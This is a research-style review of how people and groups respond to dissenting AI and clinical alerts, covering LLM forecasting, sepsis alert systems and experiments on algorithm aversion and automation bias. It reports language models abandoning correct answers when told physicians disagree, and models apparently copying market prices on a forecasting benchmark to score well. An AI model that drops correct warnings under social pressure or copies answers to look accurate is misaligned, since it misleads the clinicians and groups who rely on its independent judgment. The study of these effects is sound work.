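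Both models moved their forecasts towards the crowd's, and moved further when they had started further away. This made them more accurate. GPT-4's Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better) fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's fell from 0.22 to 0.15. But a simple average of each model's first forecast and the human median did better still, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

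Updating also causes a problem if the group later averages the AI's forecast with its own. Suppose the AI starts at 30%, sees the group's forecast of 70% and moves to 50%. Averaging 50% with 70% gives 60%, so the AI's original view counts for only a quarter of the result. The group can avoid this by recording the AI's first forecast before showing it the group's.

Updating on someone else's view helps most when that view adds something new. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three AI models read one another's forecasts and reasons before revising their own. Groups of three different models reduced their error by about 4%, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one of two conditions. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

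A model that relies heavily on human opinion can look like a good forecaster while contributing very little. Half the questions on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, come from prediction markets and similar sites, and many models see the market's price in the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates scores on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

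Dominus cautions that forecasts resembling the market price do not prove that a model copied it, and the human experts on the benchmark saw prices too. But for anyone seeking a minority warning, the comparison with the price matters more than the overall score, because a forecaster that repeated every price would score respectably without ever warning that the market was wrong.

### Confident dissent without good grounds

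A model that never gave way would also be a poor advisor, because some of its disagreements are mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 92 questions it had initially answered wrong. When a physician proposed the correct answer without giving a reason, it accepted the correction only about 20% of the time. Asked to choose between an answer labelled as the AI's and one labelled as the physician's, it kept the AI's wrong answer about 70% of the time, regardless of the order in which the two were shown.

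GPT-4o's stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors. When the model was given a physician's answer without supporting reasons, its confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 for wrong decisions and between 91 and 92 for correct ones.

Models also give answers even when they lack the relevant information, and a lucky guess looks the same as an informed answer. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses made up about 12% of the correct answers from the models they tested on general questions, and up to 57% on a set of hard science questions. The models were openly available and had to answer immediately, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial models.

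Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions meant to help models resist peers who were wrong, and every one that clearly did so also made the models less willing to accept correction from peers who were right. The strongest published method preserved an extra 7.9% of correct answers on general questions but lost 15.3% of useful corrections. Asking models to reason step by step improved both figures, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. Where they could not, as with most minority warnings, step-by-step reasoning had the same trade-off.

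### Silence, agreement and persistence

An AI's silence is less reassuring if it tends to drop its warnings when the panel disagrees. In the earlier screening example, the careful panel clears 9,425 of 10,000 patients, 20 of whom are sick. If the AI always voices its warnings, it fails to flag 2 of the 20, and a cleared patient it doesn't flag has a 0.02% chance of being sick. If it drops 40% of its warnings, which is about how often Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned correct answers when told of three physicians, it fails to flag about 9 of the 20, and the chance rises to 0.10%, more than four times as high.

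An AI's agreement is the strongest evidence when the AI has not yet seen the group's opinion. If it would have agreed whatever the facts were, its agreement is no evidence that the group is right. A group that has already stated its view can start a new conversation and give the model only the facts.

An AI's persistence is evidence that its warning is right only if it keeps correct warnings more often than false ones. The results for GPT-4o suggest that the strength of this evidence depends largely on how people object. When a physician only named another answer, the model kept its own after 98.8% of wrong objections and 80.4% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. When the physician also gave supporting reasons, it kept its answer after 68.8% of wrong objections and 6.5% of correct ones, a ratio of about 10.6.

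If those ratios applied to the warning in the screening example, its chance of being right would rise from 3.7% to 4.5% if the AI persisted after a bare objection, and to about 29% if it persisted after a reasoned one. A group that doubts a warning therefore learns more by telling the AI why than by repeating that everyone disagrees. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the wrong objections in this experiment came with an argument that GPT-4o had made up, while the correct ones came with a reference explanation. A mistaken clinician may have good reasons for objecting.

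## Clinical alerts and the effect of frequent false alarms

Most hospital alerts come from fixed rules or risk scores, not from chat assistants. Hospitals log how clinicians respond to these alerts, and the logs supply much of the evidence on how people treat a machine's warnings at work. That evidence nearly always concerns one clinician at one screen, not a group voting on a warning. If the junior physician in the sepsis case closes the message, the log will show an override (a recorded decision not to act on a machine's warning) by one person, although three people had agreed to send the patient home.

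### From trigger to response

A medication alert appears when a prescriber's order breaks a rule, for example by including a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. It often blocks the order screen until the prescriber changes the order or dismisses the alert, sometimes by picking a reason from a list. The alert therefore contradicts a decision the prescriber has already made. A sepsis alert can appear before a doctor has examined the patient. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

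Some alerts reach people who cannot use them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's home medications that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. According to *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, prescribers accepted pop-ups that interrupted them less often than any other type of alert. Hospitals had tried alternatives, including ranking alerts by risk and requiring a reason for each override, but only tailoring alerts to the separate roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to raise acceptance.

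Clinicians can also ignore an alert, which leaves no recorded decision. Only some researchers count this as an override. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) count it, along with any failure to do what the alert recommends.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. Acceptance can be much higher in other settings. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which covers 46,212 medication alerts of several kinds in Saudi Arabia, physicians accepted between 71% and 78%, with the highest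 rate in the emergency room.

Clinicians can be right to override most alerts. If four in five alerts are irrelevant, a careful prescriber will override four in five. To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to compare the patients' charts with guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

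Much of that spread depends on the type of alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, including Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing. The last column of the table shows that study's override rates multiplied by the share of overrides its reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides, as a share of all alerts |
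|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate and nearly all the kidney overrides were inappropriate. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. Only three of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

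The reviewers' verdicts are also open to question. Reviewers within each study that Poly and colleagues covered agreed closely, but the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. This suggests that research teams applied different standards as well as studying different alerts. One of the most common reasons prescribers gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient, which justifies it only if someone then does. Five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

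A second person can review overrides as they happen. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, even though they had already overridden the software's alerts on the same orders. This doesn't show that prescribers trust people more than machines, because the pharmacists objected only where they saw a real problem, while a single combination of blood thinners produced about half of all the alerts.

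### Crying wolf

Alert fatigue, also known as the cry-wolf effect, is a decline in how well clinicians respond to alerts when too many appear or too many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians dismiss a true one without considering it.

In laboratory experiments that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, individuals worked on a computer task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. About nine in ten answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter. Most of the others answered all the alarms or none.

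Matching works badly when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 12% of 1,000 alerts are true, and that, as before, a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20. Acting on every alert then causes 880 units of harm, and ignoring every alert causes 2,400. A clinician who matches by acting on a random 12% catches only about 14 of the 120 true alerts and causes about 2,220 units of harm, hardly better than ignoring them all.

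But clinicians do not choose which alerts to act on at random, since they usually have information about the patient that the software lacks. If the 12% they acted on were exactly the true alerts, ignoring the rest would do no harm. A low response rate alone is therefore not evidence of good or bad judgment. Fatigue does harm when clinicians stop looking closely enough to tell true alerts from false ones.

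Clinicians keep accepting some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. This difference looks more like a judgment about the patient, right or wrong, than weariness with alerts. By contrast, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that overrides of allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, though this could also mean that the alerts had become less relevant.

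Ray and colleagues propose diagnosing alert fatigue from a sustained fall in appropriate responses, measured against an earlier baseline and adjusted for other causes. They also expect a fatigued clinician to override all types of alert at similar rates. If prescribers mainly dismiss one important type, they may have misjudged its relevance, and explaining the danger clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

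Acting on an alarm is different from trusting that no alarm means no problem. A nurse may answer every sepsis alert and still examine patients who have not triggered one. In a laboratory study of individuals by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), an aid prone to false alarms weakened both people's response to alarms and their trust in the absence of an alarm, whereas an aid prone to misses mainly weakened that trust. Frequent false alarms may therefore help by keeping people watchful between alarms, but this takes time and attention.

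False alarms can also cause harm when people believe them. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and another in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

### Two sepsis systems

The Epic Sepsis Model and Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) both estimate a patient's risk from hospital records. Epic released its model in 2018, and a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. The model produced alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, only 183 (2.6%) had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. This is the closest the study comes to counting useful minority warnings.

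*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's area under the curve as 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for results elsewhere.

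One problem was that the model used clinicians' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who started treating an infection could raise the score and then get an alert about something they already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model performed worst when clinicians did not suspect sepsis, which is when an alert would be a minority warning.

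The developers of TREWS worked with nurses and intensive care doctors, and after feedback from clinicians they made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Clinicians enter their evaluation of each alert on a page in the patient's record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

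Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to flag 60% of septic patients in time. The table's alert volumes for this version are calculated from the study's sensitivity, prevalence and positive predictive value.

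| | Epic, first version (2021 study) | TREWS (2022 studies) | Epic, second version (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 33% | 82% | 60%, fixed by the researchers |
| Alerts per 100 encounters | 18 | 7 | about 5 to 19 |
| Alerts counted as correct | 12% | 38% of those evaluated | 13% to 26% |
| Clinicians' response | 13% acknowledged at one health system in 2023 | 89% evaluated | Not reported |
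| Patient outcomes | No effect measured | Lower mortality after prompt confirmation | No effect measured |

TREWS has the better record, but the columns are not strictly comparable because the hospitals, patients and definitions of sepsis differed. The 38% for TREWS is the share of alerts that clinicians agreed with after seeing them, so it is not an independent check. *Transforming sepsis management* gives TREWS a positive predictive value of about 27%. Staff acknowledged 13% of Epic alerts, close to the 12% that were correct in Michigan, as response matching would predict. But the two figures may come from different hospitals, and staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it.

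The number of false alarms also depends on how one counts them. With the second Epic model, clinicians who responded only to the first alert of each stay would evaluate roughly four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every score above the threshold and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 24 to 69 evaluations to find one case. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest silencing repeated alerts, and simulated a rule that does so for eight hours.

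Because sepsis is rare, the absence of an alert from the second model added little reassurance. Between 97% and 99% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis. But at MetroHealth in Cleveland, 98.2% of all patients in the analysis did not have it, compared with 99% of those without an alert. At the chosen threshold, the model failed to flag 40% of septic patients in time.

The second version did better than the first at every site and depended less on clinicians' suspicions. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

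The way Wong and colleagues defined sepsis is a problem for studying minority warnings, though. They counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. If the staff unanimously dismissed a correct alert and never changed their minds, the patient would count as free of sepsis and the alert as false. An alert could also persuade staff to treat a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and it would then count as correct.

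### Whether prompt responses saved lives

The main outcome study of TREWS, by Adams and colleagues (2022), compared septic patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts nobody confirmed in that time. After statistical adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* attributes this difference to acting on the alerts, but the study cannot show that this was the cause.

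The researchers did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the patient has typical sepsis, which is also easier to treat. A response may be slow because the ward is overloaded, which delays other care too. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make prompt action look less useful than it is. The researchers could adjust for differences in the records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and did not record.

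All the patients in this comparison had an alert, so it does not directly measure how they would have fared without TREWS. It also does not isolate minority warnings. A clinician who confirms sepsis within three hours agrees with the system and may have suspected sepsis already. Patients whom the whole team thought well enough to go home would be a small and unusual part of the data, and a benefit for the average patient may not extend to them.

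Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had measured the effects of alerts in practice. One was a trial in Thailand that assigned clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment does not by itself show that more patients survived.

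*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. But hospitals that install an alert often train staff and revise treatment rules too, so any improvement over earlier years may also reflect those changes. To measure the effect of minority warnings, researchers would have to record the team's judgment first, then show or withhold the alert at random.

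### An accurate tool that doctors opened less

Doctors may neglect advice even when it is rarely wrong. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The study involved 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet the share of clinicians using the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

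Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28%. If a physician had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance would fall to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but his figures do not establish the cause. Physicians may have had fewer new decisions to make late in a shift, or handed difficult cases to the next team. Use also fell over the four weeks, which could reflect fading novelty. Physicians still used the tool, and were more likely to do so for radiology consultations.

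These physicians chose whether to consult the AI, and the study examined how individuals used it, not how a team responded to a warning that contradicted the team's view. A tool that physicians must open themselves doesn't interrupt them with false alarms, but it cannot warn a physician who feels sure enough not to open it. A hospital could set the tool to show its most serious disagreements automatically, but would then have to keep these alerts rare enough that clinicians still read them.

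## How individuals respond to advice that contradicts them

Experiments can record what a person thought before an AI disagreed, which hospital logs rarely do. Their results seem to conflict, because people in some experiments reject advice from a machine that is more accurate than they are, while people in others follow a machine's incorrect advice, even in their own specialty. Nearly all the participants worked alone, so the results suggest how each member of a group might react to a minority warning before the group discusses it.

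### Rejecting advice that is usually right

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,300 people. Participants predicted how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before a final round, participants chose whether a person's forecasts (usually their own) or the model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, they had seen how the model performed, how the person performed, both, or neither.

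People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen the human forecaster do worse. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

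These participants chose a forecaster before they knew what it would say about the next case. Logg and colleagues tested responses to specific advice by asking 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people recruited online to make estimates, read advice and revise their estimates. The professionals gave the advice little weight, whether it was attributed to a person or an algorithm. When it was attributed to an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. But that comparison rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

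Doctors also reject correct advice within their own specialty. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Each endoscopist assessed half the videos alone first and then with an AI, and the other half in the opposite order. In nearly 16% of decisions, the endoscopists gave a wrong answer even though the AI was right.

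That figure understates how often endoscopists rejected advice that contradicted them, because in most cases they and the AI agreed. The published counts, which appear to come from the videos that endoscopists judged alone first, include 240 cases in which the endoscopist was initially wrong and the AI was right. The endoscopists corrected themselves in 86 of these and kept the wrong answer in 154, or 64%. In later interviews, they often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

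Roser and colleagues estimate that always following the AI would have made about 16% more of the assessments correct. But their estimate leaves out 55 decisions in which the endoscopist ended up right and the AI was wrong. With those included, doing so would have raised accuracy by about 11 points, from 74% to 85%.

### Following advice that is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

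| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the AI's suggestions, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the same mammograms unaided. They also saw each suggestion while reading, before committing to an answer, so they might never have formed an opinion for the AI to contradict.

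In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at such cases less often and for less time, which may help explain the drop. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain.

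Physicians can keep following an AI even as evidence against it builds up. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups recovered at the same rates. The physicians saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

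| | Drug worked equally well for both groups (105 physicians) | Drug did not work (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
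| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels made them harder to disprove. In the second experiment, physicians left an average of only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. But they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, which was good evidence that the drug did nothing.

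Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Doctors also usually do well to follow established classifications. These reasons could explain why they gave the drug as the labels suggested, but they are a weaker excuse for the physicians' final ratings, which they could have based on the recoveries they had seen.

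### The label and the contradiction

People might reject or accept advice because of what they think of machines. Logg and colleagues measured one such effect, algorithm appreciation. When people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if it supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 if it supposedly came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting songs' chart rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

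Even so, people underused the algorithm. In another experiment, participants learned that its advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. According to Logg and colleagues, they should have adopted it outright, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

Telling doctors that advice came from an AI may not change how they respond to it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed a human specialist or an AI had written them. They also rated the advice equally highly.

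Whether advice contradicts a person's own judgment probably matters more than its label. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. They had about the same confidence in the algorithm in both cases, but more confidence in themselves than in another participant. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases.

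The study of internists is inconclusive on this question because equal adoption rates do not show how often the advice contradicted what the doctors already thought. A consultant's advice often fills a gap in a doctor's knowledge, and that is easier to accept than being told one is wrong. A better test would vary both the label and whether the advice contradicts the doctor's recorded opinion.

### Testing the explanations

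One possible explanation is that people defend an answer they have already given but accept an AI's answer if they see it first. The mammography and drug experiments fit this explanation because participants in both saw the AI's view first. Sánchez likewise describes good use of AI as forming hypotheses before consulting it, but presents this as an untested proposal.

But answering first does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants diagnosed all the images unaided, then saw them again in a new order with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three. The table compares the results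 with those for the endoscopists and for the people judging hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment.

| People who answered first | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants judging hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% | 28% |
| Endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) | 36% (86 of 240) | 29% (20 of 70) |
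| Doctors and students judging eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | 51% (784 of 1,530) | 54% (174 of 322) |

The eardrum figures are approximate because the published counts work out to 70% correct with the AI, while the paper reports 75%. Participants saw the images in a different order the second time, which may have made them feel less committed to their first answers. But they had recorded those answers, and they still gave up about half of the correct ones when the AI disagreed. Answering first may make people more resistant to advice, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show how much.

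People can also become less willing to follow an AI when they recognise its mistakes. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues saw each forecast beside the true result, so every miss was obvious. In the drug experiments, one patient's outcome could not prove a label wrong, because even a patient who was sensitive to the drug might not recover. To find the errors, the physicians had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients, and nobody told them to. People may therefore stop trusting a good advisor after a few obvious errors, yet keep trusting a bad one whose errors, like the Epic Sepsis Model's, show up only in the statistics.

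Experts are often harder to sway than less experienced people, but they are not reliably better at recognising which advice is wrong. The security professionals resisted advice more than lay people did, which lowered their accuracy, while the most experienced radiologists benefited from following fewer wrong suggestions. The four expert endoscopists corrected 28% of their errors when the AI was right, compared with 38% for the other 18, but both groups abandoned about 28% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. In the eardrum study, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the most accurate on the three images with wrong advice, mainly because they knew more to begin with. The advice still lowered their accuracy from 56% to 36%, a larger drop in percentage points than in any other group.

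People's confidence in their own answer seems to predict their response better than their opinion of AI. Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants an easier target for earning a bonus, a forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were more confident than the others in their own forecasts but equally confident in the model, and they chose the model less often. In the eardrum study, participants were less sure of their first answers on the three images with wrong advice than on the other images, averaging 3.2 and 4.0 respectively on a six-point scale. Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their trust in the particular AI being studied predicted how often they gave the drug. Self-confidence is a good guide only if people are confident when they are right and not when they are wrong, but Roser and colleagues found that experts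 were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was correct.

How objective a task seems does little to explain the conflict. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, which seems subjective. They also cite earlier work in which people preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes, so objectivity may matter for personal taste. But the endoscopists were answering a factual question that a biopsy could settle, and they both rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice.

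These results are consistent with each other if people's response to advice depends mainly on how sure they are of their own judgment when they see it. A junior physician may accept an AI's reading of an unfamiliar heart tracing because she has no reading of her own. An hour later, even if her opinion of the AI has not changed, she may dismiss its sepsis warning because she has examined the patient and feels sure of her own diagnosis.

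### How one person can make both mistakes

People can also reject correct advice and accept wrong advice on the same task. Suppose a doctor accepts 35% of the advice that contradicts her but cannot tell good advice from bad. She will then reject 65% of the correct advice and accept 35% of the wrong advice. If the AI is right in 62 of 100 disagreements, as in Berger and colleagues' data, she will reject correct advice about 40 times and accept wrong advice about 13 times.

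Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates two quantities here. Discrimination (d′) measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Response bias (c) measures how inclined they are to reject advice of either kind. If H is the share of correct contrary advice they accept and F is the share of wrong contrary advice they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

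c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who accepts 90% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

If every abandoned answer counts as accepted advice, the figures in the last table give a d′ of about 0.06 for the hotel reviews, 0.20 for the endoscopists and −0.07 for the eardrums. People in all three studies could hardly tell when the AI was right to contradict them. Their response bias differed much more, at 0.55, 0.46 and −0.07, so the first two groups leaned towards rejecting advice and the third did not.

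These figures pool many people, so not every participant necessarily made both mistakes. They may also understate how well people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because an AI often makes mistakes on cases that people find hard too. On their own, participants had correctly diagnosed 67% of the eardrums that the AI got right, but only 41% of those it got wrong.

People who cannot tell good advice from bad can only trade one mistake, rejecting good advice, for the other, accepting bad advice. The endoscopists changed 86 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 66. Had they accepted 60% of all contrary advice, they would have corrected 144 answers and spoiled 42, a net gain of 102. They would have made about twice as many errors of overreliance but still been more accurate, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Warnings about rare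 conditions are usually wrong, so accepting them as readily would lower accuracy, although the harm from missing a true warning might still justify it.

### What explanations change

An explanation should help people tell good advice from bad if it lets them check the AI's reasoning, but it may just make all the advice more convincing.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators decided which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. The evaluators worked without AI, with an AI's recommendations alone, or with the same recommendations plus written rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. Rationales increased this reliance, particularly when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.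 Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators took a coherent rationale as a sign of a correct judgment.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports the team's later finding that AI recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with those of evaluators working alone. Evaluators followed the same recommendations more often when rationales were included, but those recommendations did not improve their decisions. The paper concludes that the safest design for this kind of screening is to leave the rationales out. An earlier abstract from the team had reported that both forms of AI help improved on unaided evaluation, so the effect of rationales on accuracy is less settled than their effect on persuasion.

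Image-based explanations have not solved the problem either. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a study in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Images of this kind do not show whether the model's conclusion is correct.

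Explanations may help more if they reveal a fault in the advice instead of arguing for it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made simulated parole decisions fairer. The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves to control how biased the advice was, and they caution that the results may not carry over to real AI systems.

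People also have to notice when an explanation does not match the facts. Bihorac describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult accurate advice throughout, and the other half received advice with planted errors in three cases. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle activity test that was not in the physicians' information. Clinicians who receive a sepsis warning can at least check that the findings it cites are in the patient's record before they judge its argument.

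## What group discussion does to the AI's opinion

A clinician who receives the sepsis warning with colleagues present also sees how they respond to it. If the senior physician dismisses it, the nurse may keep her own doubts to herself. If she says the patient looked unwell to her too, the physicians may go back and check. Psychologists have studied lone human dissenters in groups since the 1950s, but few experiments have used an AI as the dissenter.

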